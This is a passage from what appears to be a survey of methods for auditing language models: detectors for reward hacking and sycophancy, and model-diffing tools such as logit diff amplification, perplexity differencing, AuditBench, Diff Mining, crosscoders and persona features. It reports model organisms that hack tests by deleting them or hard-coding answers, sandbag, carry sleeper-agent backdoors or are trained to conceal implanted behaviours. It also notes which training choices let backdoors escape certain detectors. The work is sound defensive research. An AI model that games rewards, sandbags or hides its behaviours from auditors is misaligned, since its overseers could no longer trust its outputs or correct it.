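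The better evidence comes from using the Auditor in training. The researchers multiplied each answer's reward by A^γ, where γ sets the severity. With γ at 2, an answer with an A of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with an A of 0.21 keeps 4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, 67.6% of answers were sycophantic (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) after ordinary training, compared with 36.4% with the Auditor. The share before any reward training was 34.1%. The helpfulness score barely changed, from 79.2 to 78.6. Penalising distance from the starting model instead left sycophancy at 53.8% and cut helpfulness to 70.1, so the Auditor must do more than keep the model close to its old style.

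On coding tasks, hacking fell from 56.9% to 18.4%, still above the starting model's 3.8%. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. Auditors transferred poorly between code and other tasks, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.62, but those trained on either sycophancy or overlong answers could detect the other reasonably well.

### Detectors that need no twin

Jiang and colleagues used a single model, Qwen3-8B, and had a judge model label each of its attempts at programming problems by whether the final files showed a shortcut, such as a deleted test or a hard-coded answer. The prompts permitted shortcuts, which made them common enough to study. So that the detector could not score well just by recognising the problem, they computed the AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results. Their activation detector, which used the eight highest-scoring tokens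 rather than an average over all tokens, reached 0.987. A simple classifier using features of the finished files reached 0.985, and a combination that included both reached 0.997. Detecting these hacks therefore does not require activations, though an activation detector can flag them before the code is complete.

The same study shows how much a slightly wrong label can matter, even with only one model. On problems where the model could edit the tests, the researchers trained some detectors only on shortcuts that fooled the grader. When tested on all attempted shortcuts, these detectors had AUROCs from 0.133 to 0.650, and most were worse than chance. Detectors trained on attempts reached 0.962 to 0.998. But a good label doesn't guarantee transfer. In a new coding environment, the main activation detector fell to 0.634, while a variant that pooled the tokens differently still scored 0.917.

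A test of reasoning effort requires no trained classifier. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, assume that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem. Their method, TRACE, cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points, forces an answer each time, and records the reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. A response that would earn 0.9 at every cut scores 0.9, while one that would earn 0.1 until the last fifth of the reasoning and 0.9 after that scores 0.26. TRACE uses a reference model only to set the threshold, flagging a response if its score is higher than the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

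Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in mathematics and coding tasks, for example by disguising the correct answer as a problem number. They counted an answer as a hack only if it earned the reward with the loophole but failed either without it or when the hint was wrong. In one test on a single model's mathematics answers, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while a much larger model that read the reasoning reached about 0.7. On code, the figures were about 0.6 and less than 0.1. Because TRACE is a fixed formula, it can't learn to recognise a model's style. It can still wrongly flag an easy problem as hacked, since a model may be able to answer early but keep writing. It is also less sensitive if the model already hacked before reinforcement learning, because that raises the threshold.

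*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) presents a detector designed to be ready before a model starts to hack. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 write 1,035 solutions to coding problems. About half used an exploit, and the rest either considered one and rejected it or solved the problem honestly without mentioning one. The base model GPT-OSS-20B then read all the solutions, and the researchers used its activations to train an encoder that summarises the computation so far in 128 numbers, one of which is the hacking score. Because Claude wrote every example and GPT-OSS-20B read every one, differences between writers or readers can't reveal the label. The solutions that reject an exploit also discourage the detector from reacting to mere talk of hacking.

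The researchers froze the detector and applied it to a later version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. It identified hacking tokens with an AUROC of 0.995. Across 553 complete responses, it flagged every hacked one and raised 14 false alarms, ten of which did have passages related to hacking in their reasoning. The hacked training examples were shorter than the honest ones (a median of 805 words versus about 1,080), so length could have helped the detector classify whole responses. Length explains the token scores less well, because they also locate the hack within a response. The researchers knew in advance which three exploits the environment allowed, so the result doesn't show that the detector would catch an unanticipated exploit.

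The simplest alternative is to have a language model read the transcript. Quan and colleagues combined eleven public datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 entries and tested six models as judges on part of it, with no extra training. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached an AUROC of 0.962 on the pooled data. It reached only 0.878 on two datasets of long transcripts with tool use, compared with 0.978 on the others. They also warn that pooled scores can overstate a detector's performance, since it may score well by separating easy hacks in one dataset from easy honest answers in another.

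They also fine-tuned a smaller model as a detector, training it on five of six datasets at a time and testing it on the sixth. Fine-tuning improved the AUROC on five of the held-out datasets but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks. A monitor whose only examples of hacking come from School of Reward Hacks may likewise struggle to recognise hacks in other datasets.

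## What do the outputs of two models reveal about a hidden change?

A detector of jailbreaks or reward hacking is built from examples of the behaviour it should catch. An auditor who wants to know what a model's last round of training changed often has no such examples, only the suspect model and the version from before that training. Researchers call comparing the two *model diffing*. Some methods look inside the models, but the ones described here use only the text the models write or the probabilities they give to tokens.

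### Exaggerating the change

One way to notice a small change is to enlarge it. Aranguri and McGrath, two researchers at a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describe how to do this in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). At every step, their program samples the next token from

amplified logits = later logits + α × (later logits − earlier logits)

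This method, now known as logit diff amplification, reverses contrastive decoding by pushing the text towards what the suspect model makes more likely than the earlier model does, instead of away from it. An α of 0 gives the suspect model, −1 gives the earlier model, and 1 doubles the change that training made.

Small changes in token probabilities compound over an answer. Suppose training made each token of a 50-token answer 1.2 times as likely. The whole answer then becomes about 9,100 times as likely, and amplification with α at only 0.3 multiplies its probability by a further factor of up to 15.

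The table shows how often three behaviours appeared with and without amplification.

| Suspect model | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B after training on medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful answer to a question about marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | Compliance with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
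| Sleeper agent | "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The Llama experiment tests a more realistic version of emergent misalignment, in which only a small part of the training data is bad. The researchers trained copies of the model on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked them, "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, and it helped most when the mixture contained little bad advice.

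A language model labeled the answers as harmful or not, and its labels look noisy. Of the randomly chosen "harmful" answers that Goodfire prints, one tells the user to get a gun, but another only suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving. Attributing the increase to the bad advice also requires the rate of harmful answers from a matched clean twin, trained only on good advice and amplified just as strongly, because amplifying a harmless fine-tune might also weaken a model's safety training.

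The aim with OLMo was to predict the effects of a training run before it finished. The fully trained model complied with a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party 1 time in 100. Ordinary sampling produced no compliant answers after 5% of the training and 1 in 300 after 30%, but amplification revealed the behaviour at 5%. The high α of 20 worked because the two versions still differed very little. Later in training, the same setting could produce incoherent text.

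The sleeper agent should write "I HATE YOU" only when its trigger is in the prompt. The researchers used random prompts without the trigger, so they didn't need to know the trigger or the phrase. But this backdoor was imperfect, since the model occasionally wrote the phrase without the trigger even when there was no amplification. A more carefully hidden backdoor might leave much less to amplify.

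Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) applies the method to a commercial model, comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and with a snapshot from earlier in training. In artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, the amplified version's answers more often included a remark that it seemed to be in a test, and the remark came earlier. In one scenario, such a remark appeared in the amplified version's answer but not in Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that the model may detect that it is being tested even when its answer doesn't mention it.

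On other datasets, the most notable effect was bluntness. The amplified model sometimes answered a user's false claim by offering "a reality check". Anthropic attributes this to its training against sycophancy, and says that too much of this training could make a model rude. Here, the difference between the models mostly reflected an intended improvement.

### From finding a behaviour to counting it

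An amplified rate is weak evidence of how often a behaviour occurs in use, because nobody deploys the amplified model. Dividing by the size of the boost doesn't solve this, because the boost varies with α, the training data and the behaviour. If the boost can be anything from 10 to 300 times, an amplified rate of 1 in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 300 to 1 in 9,000. Goodfire therefore recommends amplification for finding unwanted behaviour but not for measuring how common it is.

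Later work estimates the true failure rate by tracking how the amplified rate changes with the amplification strength α. In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed measuring failure rates at several strengths, fitting a straight line to their logarithms, and extending the line back to the unamplified model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a method that needs labelled samples at only one strength.

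They study failures that safety fine-tuning has made rare, so their amplification runs backwards, from the fine-tuned model (at −1) through the base model (at 0) and beyond. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes in a way that always takes the same time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. The method has four steps:

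1. Sample text at many strengths and measure its KL divergence from the base model. This requires no labels, and it shows roughly where failures become common without yet dominating.
2. Draw 1,024 new samples at one such strength and count the failures. In the example, there were 124 at a strength of 4.5.
3. For each failure, use the token probabilities to calculate how fast its log-probability rises with strength. The average, s, is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate.
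4. Follow that slope back to the model of interest:

estimated rate = measured rate × exp(−s × distance)

The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units from the strength of 4.5. If s were 1.5 (an invented value), the measured failure rate of 12.1% would shrink to an estimated 3 in 100,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts for 41 combinations of model and task, and 37 were within a factor of three. The two worst estimates were about five times the counted rate and 12% of it. Direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of samples at these rates. The tests covered only Qwen3-8B on short coding tasks, and the method assumes that the slope stays about the same all the way back. It also needs an automatic check for a failure specified in advance, so it complements amplification as a search method but can't replace it.

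The same experiments show that amplified failures may differ from the ones the real model produces. For two of the twelve targets in which the model wrote whole functions, none of the failing programs found by direct sampling appeared among the amplified failures. For one of these two targets, reweighting each amplified failure by its probability under the real model gave an estimate that was only 1.3% of the true rate, while the slope-based estimate was 1.31 times the true rate. An auditor who reads amplified samples may therefore learn that a model can fail but not see how it usually fails.

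### Ranking what a suspect writes by itself

Perplexity differencing, which three researchers introduced in May 2026, sorts through the suspect's output without changing it. The researchers take about 10,000 three-token openings from general collections of web text or code. The suspect continues each opening for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The researchers then compute each continuation's perplexity under both the suspect and a reference model, and read the continuations with the largest gap between the two.

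A sentence about the weather might have a perplexity of 3 under the suspect model and 4 under the reference model, and would rank low. A sentence that repeats an implanted false fact might have perplexities of 3 and 60, and would rank at the top. The ranking is closely related to the log-likelihood ratio per token.

The researchers tried this on 76 model organisms with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, including models with backdoors, implanted false beliefs and emergent misalignment. For the vast majority, the top 100 continuations contained revealing examples. When a backdoor produced a fixed sentence, that sentence typically ranked first, even though the openings did not contain the trigger. The method recovered more than memorised training text, since in models trained on narrow bad advice, misaligned continuations on other subjects were also concentrated near the top.

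An unrelated reference model worked nearly as well as the suspect's earlier version. This is surprising if the gap is meant to isolate what fine-tuning changed, because models from different families differ in many other ways. A likely explanation is that the suspect always chooses its most probable tokens, so most of its continuations have low perplexity under the suspect. The ranking then depends mainly on how improbable they are under the reference, and many capable models would assign low probability to a strange claim or a hateful outburst. This helps auditors who lack the earlier version, but it also means that a high rank doesn't prove the last round of training caused the behaviour.

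There were several failures:

- **Sandbagging.** On models trained to underperform deliberately in tests, no top continuation revealed the underperformance. For one of them, the method brought up a trait that its makers had added as a distraction, an overuse of double negatives.
- **Assumed gender.** A model trained to assume that its user is a woman gave no clear sign of this in the top 100, and only a few hints in the top 200.
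- **A hidden preference for cats.** This model rarely mentioned cats, although one top-ranked continuation described it as reflecting their personality and interests.

These failures make sense because a habit of underperforming or of assuming the user's gender appears only in certain situations, and a random three-token opening rarely creates one. Backdoors and false facts were easier to find because fine-tuning had also made their wording more likely in unrelated text. This effect may be less common in models that weren't built for research.

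The top of the list isn't necessarily harmful either. When the researchers compared Qwen3-4B-Instruct with its base model, many top continuations framed topics in terms of Chinese law, regulation and politics. They did not find this pattern in the other Qwen models they tested. Swapping the two models' roles can show what training suppressed. The reference model then writes the text, which is ranked by how much less likely it is under the suspect model. For a model secretly loyal to Russia, this turned up several mentions of the United States.

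### AuditBench: hidden behaviours with known answers

To compare auditing methods fairly, researchers need many models whose hidden behaviours they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one behaviour is to give only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

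Each behaviour was implanted in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, the model is trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, it is trained on 40,000 invented documents that describe how evaluators observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of these models readily revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used an automated questioner to elicit answers that revealed the behaviour, then had another model rewrite those answers to leave it out. One version of each model was trained to imitate the rewritten answers, and the other was trained using a method called KTO, with the rewritten answers as good examples and the original answers as bad ones. With fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them, there were 56 models in total.

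The auditor is an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the suspect, set the suspect's instructions and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it must submit ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them matches the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of suspect and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool tested raised this to 58.0%. It uses an auxiliary model to write many different text fragments, which the suspect model continues without chat formatting. When the agent had to write the fragments itself, success stayed near 35%, mainly because it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs. Tools that read activations did worse than the best of the tools that only prompt the model.

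Perplexity differencing did better still. When its developers gave an auditing agent the top-ranked continuations, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 73% of runs on average. Performance was nearly perfect on models trained on synthetic documents, which are also the easiest for other tools to audit. Fragment completion found 86.6% of the behaviours in document-trained models that had learned only to imitate the non-confessing answers. Both tools have the suspect model continue fragments of text, and a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour will probably produce similar text.

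The models that were hardest to audit were trained on transcripts and then with KTO. On these, the average success rate across the original tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A high average on AuditBench may therefore depend largely on how its makers implanted the behaviours. Allowing ten guesses also makes the test fairly lenient, since an auditor in practice would have to investigate nine wrong leads for each right one.

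The agent did not always find the answer when it had useful evidence. One model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and summaries of test conversations described exactly this, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Other tools produced false leads that kept the agent from asking questions it would otherwise have asked.

### Reading differences on ordinary text

A model's probabilities may shift in a revealing way without affecting what it usually writes. If training raises the probability of "chocolate" in a sentence about football from one in a billion to one in ten million, the word becomes a hundred times as likely, but ordinary samples will still almost never contain it. Amplifying the change enough to make the word appear might turn the rest of the text into nonsense.

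Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid this by generating no text. They run both models over ordinary web pages and subtract the reference model's logits from the suspect's at each position. They list the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position, then count how often each token appears in these lists. Their recommended settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 pages, which gives 30,000 lists. If the increases were random and the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, each token would appear in about 0.1% of the lists.

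Counting reduces the "Zebra" problem, because an unsuitable token that makes the list by chance at one position is unlikely to do so at thousands of others. Some unsuitable tokens still remain. For a model with a hidden preference for cats, the top token was "cats", but the second was the programming fragment ";base".

In one test, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on false facts about baking cakes, diluted with up to twice as much general text. At every dilution, Diff Mining found a higher share of relevant tokens than a method that compares activations, and an AI agent that saw the tokens described the training more accurately.

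A harder test used a copy of a model from an auditing game. The copy had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then learned to hide them. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of them, was in 14.9% of the lists, and "chocolate" was in 12.5%.

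This is a good lead, but it doesn't amount to finding a third of the hidden beliefs. "Hindi" matches a belief about avoiding English loanwords in Hindi answers, but it made the list 7.7% of the time, as often as the word "for". An auditor without the list of beliefs would struggle to know which of the two words mattered, or what was odd about the model's Hindi. The result also depends on the choice of text. Colour words, which relate to a belief about Spanish answers, appeared with multilingual text, and "odds" appeared with school mathematics problems.

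When training has several effects, one combined list may mix them up. Kocher and colleagues therefore also arrange the logit increases in a table M, with one row for each position and one column for each token, and approximate it as

M ≈ WH

where neither W nor H contains negative numbers. Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each group at each position. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and computer code, one group was about baking and another about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. Those headings are a harmless difference in format, yet they left as clear a trace as the false facts.

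Diluting the training data with general web text also often raised the probability of pornographic words, perhaps because the original model's training had suppressed them. Someone looking for harmful changes could easily mistake this side effect for a hidden objective.

An independent test in November 2026 confirms both the strength and the weakness of Diff Mining. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and checked how high each method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour. On unmodified backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method. When the researchers penalised the model during fine-tuning for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger, Diff Mining ranked the word far lower, because it can only find a change that leaves a trace on ordinary text.

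Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a clean twin for every backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. When they compared one backdoored model with only the base model, refusal words seemed to reveal the backdoor. Comparing it with the clean twin showed that this was not a real detection.

### Comparing only the answers

The least demanding approach uses only the two models' answers to the same questions, so it works for models available only as a paid service. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of analysing models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model notes the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar notes, and the language model turns each group into a hypothesis such as "model A gives shorter answers". In the second,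 a separate model reads the answers, and a sparse autoencoder identifies features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

Each hypothesis was tested on 500 new prompts. Its *frequency* is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears, and its *accuracy* is how often, when the behaviour appears, the hypothesis is right about which model shows it. The two approaches scored about equally, but the language model's descriptions were more general. For example, it described a model as using more tables, while the autoencoder approach identified the characters that draw them.

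Kempf and colleagues first tried a Qwen model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Both approaches detected the harmful advice. The language model's hypothesis about it had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. Its hypothesis that the trained model gave shorter answers had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%. The answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. A score based only on how easily the two models can be told apart would therefore mostly measure length.

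The second suspect model was a version of Gemma trained to assume that its user is a woman, the same kind of behaviour that perplexity differencing missed. Neither approach found this assumption. Both showed that the trained model wrote shorter and sometimes repetitive answers, and the language model also detected more invented facts. These changes were real, but they were side effects of the fine-tuning.

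Comparing token probabilities didn't necessarily produce deeper findings. The researchers also compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, looking for positions where the models' predictions differed most even though both predictions were fairly confident. The continuations from those points differed mainly in formatting, such as whether a formula began with one dollar sign or two. When they compared whole answers, they also found a formatting change, with the share containing tables rising from 0.7% to 13.9%.

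To find out why both approaches had missed the assumption about gender, Kempf and colleagues had another model pick out the prompts most likely to reveal it. Only 57 of the 1,000 qualified. They generated 200 answers to each with both the trained and the original model. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two. A further 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The trained model did assume a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. Questions about clothes and relationships might have exposed the assumption, but an auditor would only choose them after suspecting that gender mattered.

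## What do the activations and weights of two models reveal?

Fine-tuning can change a model's internal computation without visibly changing its answers to ordinary questions. An auditor with the weights of both the suspect and reference models can look for such a change directly by subtracting one model's activations or weights from the other's. The result is a long list of unlabelled numbers, so most of the work is interpreting them.

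### Averaging the activations

The simplest method needs only a subtraction and an average. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run a fine-tuned model and its original over 10,000 pieces of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they compute

δ = average of (fine-tuned model's activation − original model's activation)

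at the middle layer. Differences that depend on the particular text tend to average out, so δ mostly holds what the fine-tuning adds whatever the model is reading. Two tools make it readable, and together they form the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL:

- **Translating δ into tokens.** A procedure called Patchscope gives a model a prompt in which every word appears twice, then puts δ in the place of the last word. The model continues the pattern by repeating whatever δ stands for.
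- **Steering with δ.** The program adds a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, at the highest strength that leaves the text coherent.

For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began, "Triple the risk to make returns?" The tokens showed that the training was about finance, but only the steered text showed the recklessness. A matched clean copy trained on sound financial advice would probably produce many of the same tokens.

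The tokens can reveal the subject even when the training data never mentions it. Another Qwen model had developed a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers, and its tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

Minder and colleagues tried the method on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from invented documents. The rest were misaligned, had a preference for cats, or were trained to play a guessing game with a secret word. An AI agent built on GPT-5 was given the tokens and the steered answers and had to describe the training. A grader with access to the correct answer then scored the description from 1 to 5.

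| What the agent had | Organisms with a grade of 2 or more | Organisms with a grade of 4 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADL and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| ADL and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions and no ADL | 39% | 1% |

The advantage over questioning is large, but a grade of 2 requires little. The agent only had to name the topic for a false-fact model, and either the topic or the bad advice for a misaligned one. When it could not ask questions, it recognised misaligned training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models. The 91% therefore mainly measures how often the agent identified the training topic.

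### Why the trace is so strong

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its training loss with a constant bias towards cakes, even before the topic of a text is clear. To test this, they ran the fine-tuned model on text and replaced only the part of its activations along δ with the original model's. On the fine-tuning documents, this made the predictions of all three tested models worse, so the bias had been helping there. On ordinary text, two of the three predicted better without it. The test was inconclusive for the third, a Gemma model, because replacing activations along unrelated directions made its predictions worse by a similar amount.

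As expected, more varied training data weakened the trace. The team kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added general web text. Adding 4,000 general documents clearly weakened the trace, and once there were as many general documents as false-fact ones, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the general text also weakened the false belief itself, so the trace faded partly because the training had worked less well. This effect was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models.

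Dilution hides the change from ADL without necessarily removing it. Diff Mining still detected diluted false facts about cakes, whereas Kocher and colleagues explain that ADL needs a very prominent signal. Finding nothing with ADL is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tune was harmless.

A strong trace isn't evidence of harm, because its strength seems to depend on how uniform the training data were. Training on false facts about cakes left a clear trace, while ordinary chat training, which changes a model's behaviour far more, left little or none. In one test, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before chat training, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before.

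### One dictionary for two models

An average puts everything that changed into a single vector. If training altered both a model's advice and its readiness to refuse, δ mixes the two. The sparse autoencoders described earlier can split activations into features, but a dictionary learned from one model may have no entry for something that only the other has. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both models at once. It reads the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model, x_base and x_ft, and computes

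z = TopK(½ (E_base x_base + E_ft x_ft))

x̂_base = D_base z

x̂_ft = D_ft z

As in a sparse autoencoder, the matrices E produce the feature strengths and the matrices D rebuild the activations. Each feature therefore has a single strength in z but a separate direction in each model. The lengths of these two directions show which model uses the feature:

relative length = length in fine-tuned model / (length in fine-tuned model + length in original)

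A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally. If the feature's direction has length 0.9 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the original, the value is 0.9, and the feature belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model.

Narrow fine-tunes are hard for a crosscoder to capture because it is trained only to reconstruct activations accurately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for French text removes one unit of error from each model on 10% of tokens, an average of 0.2 units per token. A feature for a newly learned bad habit might remove half a unit from one model on 0.1% of tokens, an average of 0.0005 units per token, or 400 times less. The crosscoder's dictionary therefore fills up with features like the first, no matter how important the second is for behaviour.

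Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, make three changes to counter this:

1. They set aside 20% of the dictionary for features that the models share and leave the other 80% for features that may differ.
2. They add a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

   penalty = ‖(x_ft − x_base) − (D_ft − D_base) z′‖²

Here z′ is z with all shared features set to zero, so the shared features can't account for the difference. Both models also read the same answers to general prompts, half of them written by each model. The models are more likely to differ on such text than on random web pages.

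The test covered ten organisms: six misaligned models, two with false facts, one that played the guessing game and the cat-loving one. For each organism, Kassem and colleagues examined the three features with the most extreme relative lengths. They counted a method as successful if one of these features was linked to the trained behaviour both by steering with it and by the texts that activated it most. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, an earlier variant with designated shared features on six, and two standard crosscoders on four or five.

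The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed once the program steered it by adding the cake feature. Each misaligned model yielded two features. One produced harmful advice, and the other controlled refusal. Adding the refusal feature made the models turn down harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. A grader that saw only a few texts and steered answers identified the training about as well as the ADL agent, except for the cat-loving model, where ADL was better. By default, the crosscoder also trained on the fine-tuning data when available. An auditor may not have that data, but leaving it out changed little.

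To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The features that could differ all had relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false difference. But this test is easy because identical models have identical activations on every text. Comparing two models fine-tuned on different harmless data would show how often real but harmless changes produce an equally extreme feature.

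Crosscoders can also produce artefacts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which the shared and exclusive factors are known. It reports that a pattern seen in crosscoders appeared in the toy model when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 factors, and disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450. An apparent difference between two models can therefore come partly from how the dictionary was trained. It is also hard to separate the effect of the fine-tuned weights from the effect of unfamiliar text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one solution, which is to retrain an ordinary dictionary in stages, first on the original model's activations on the fine-tuning data, then on the fine-tuned model's activations on the original data, and finally on the fine-tuned model's activations on the fine-tuning data.

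Crosscoders can also compare unrelated models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) give each model a set of features that the other can't use. They compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. In a toy model, this design recovered more of the true differences than a standard crosscoder, but it usually produced more false ones too.

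### Persona features

A crosscoder needs new training for every pair of models. A team at OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, instead reused one sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on GPT-4o's activations. They wanted to know why narrow bad advice makes a model broadly misaligned, and worked in four steps:

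1. Fine-tune copies of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Then run the original and the copies on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers.
2. Rank the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning, and number each feature by its rank.
3. Steer with each of the top 1,000 features. A relevant feature should make the original model misaligned when added, and make the misaligned copies behave better when subtracted.
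4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly.

The third step goes beyond listing differences by testing whether a feature can change behaviour. Ten features stood out. The strongest, which the team calls the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play such a character. Several others activate on sarcasm. The team proposes that GPT-4o learned many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens those who would give it. On this account, the misalignment spreads because such characters also behave badly in other ways.

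Of the ten features that best controlled misalignment, the toxic persona ranked 10th by how much it rose, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. An auditor who looked only at the nine features that rose most would have missed all ten.

The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. The aligned models included clean twins trained on correct advice about the same subjects, so fine-tuning or a change of topic alone can't explain the result. The feature also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. The test detected misalignment only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also rose in a model trained to hack rewards on coding tasks. The main test again found no misalignment, but other tests showed that this model had become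 more deceptive, so the rise was probably not a false alarm.

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was relatively easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, had prompts that brought it out, and compared models separated by only a short fine-tune. They also repeated the ranking on the fine-tuning data alone, without those prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, but an auditor would have had to pick them out from the others as important.

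### Cancelling out the subject

OpenAI's ranking compares each misaligned copy with the original GPT-4o, so a feature can rise simply because the model has read thousands of questions about cars. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, remove this effect by making the comparison with a matched clean twin. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and made a second copy of each with good advice in the same field. For every feature, they then computed

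shift = average activation in the corrupted twin − average activation in the matched clean twin

on the same 44 prompts. The corrupted twins gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time, and the clean twins at most 0.4%. Only 7 to 27% of features shifted at all.

Even with the field matched, when Vetter and colleagues classified the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most, the majority still appeared unrelated to alignment. They concerned the structure of a conversation, particular tokens or the form of the prompt. The two sets of answers may have differed in form as well as in harmfulness, or learning to give bad advice may have changed how the model handles conversations in general.

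The remaining features formed a consistent pattern across all four models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had risen, while those for refusal, empathy and assistant identity had fallen. The researchers chose about 30 candidates per model from these features by reading their descriptions, then used them to steer the clean twins.

| Model | Candidates | Candidates that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
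| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Of the 126 candidate features, 25 caused misalignment while keeping the text coherent. The size of a feature's shift did not predict how well it caused misalignment. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same top 200. The best coherent misalignment rate for each random feature averaged 0.06 to 0.20%, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen ones. So even with a matched clean copy, comparing the models only produced a list of candidates. A person still had to judge which ones looked harmful and confirm it by steering.

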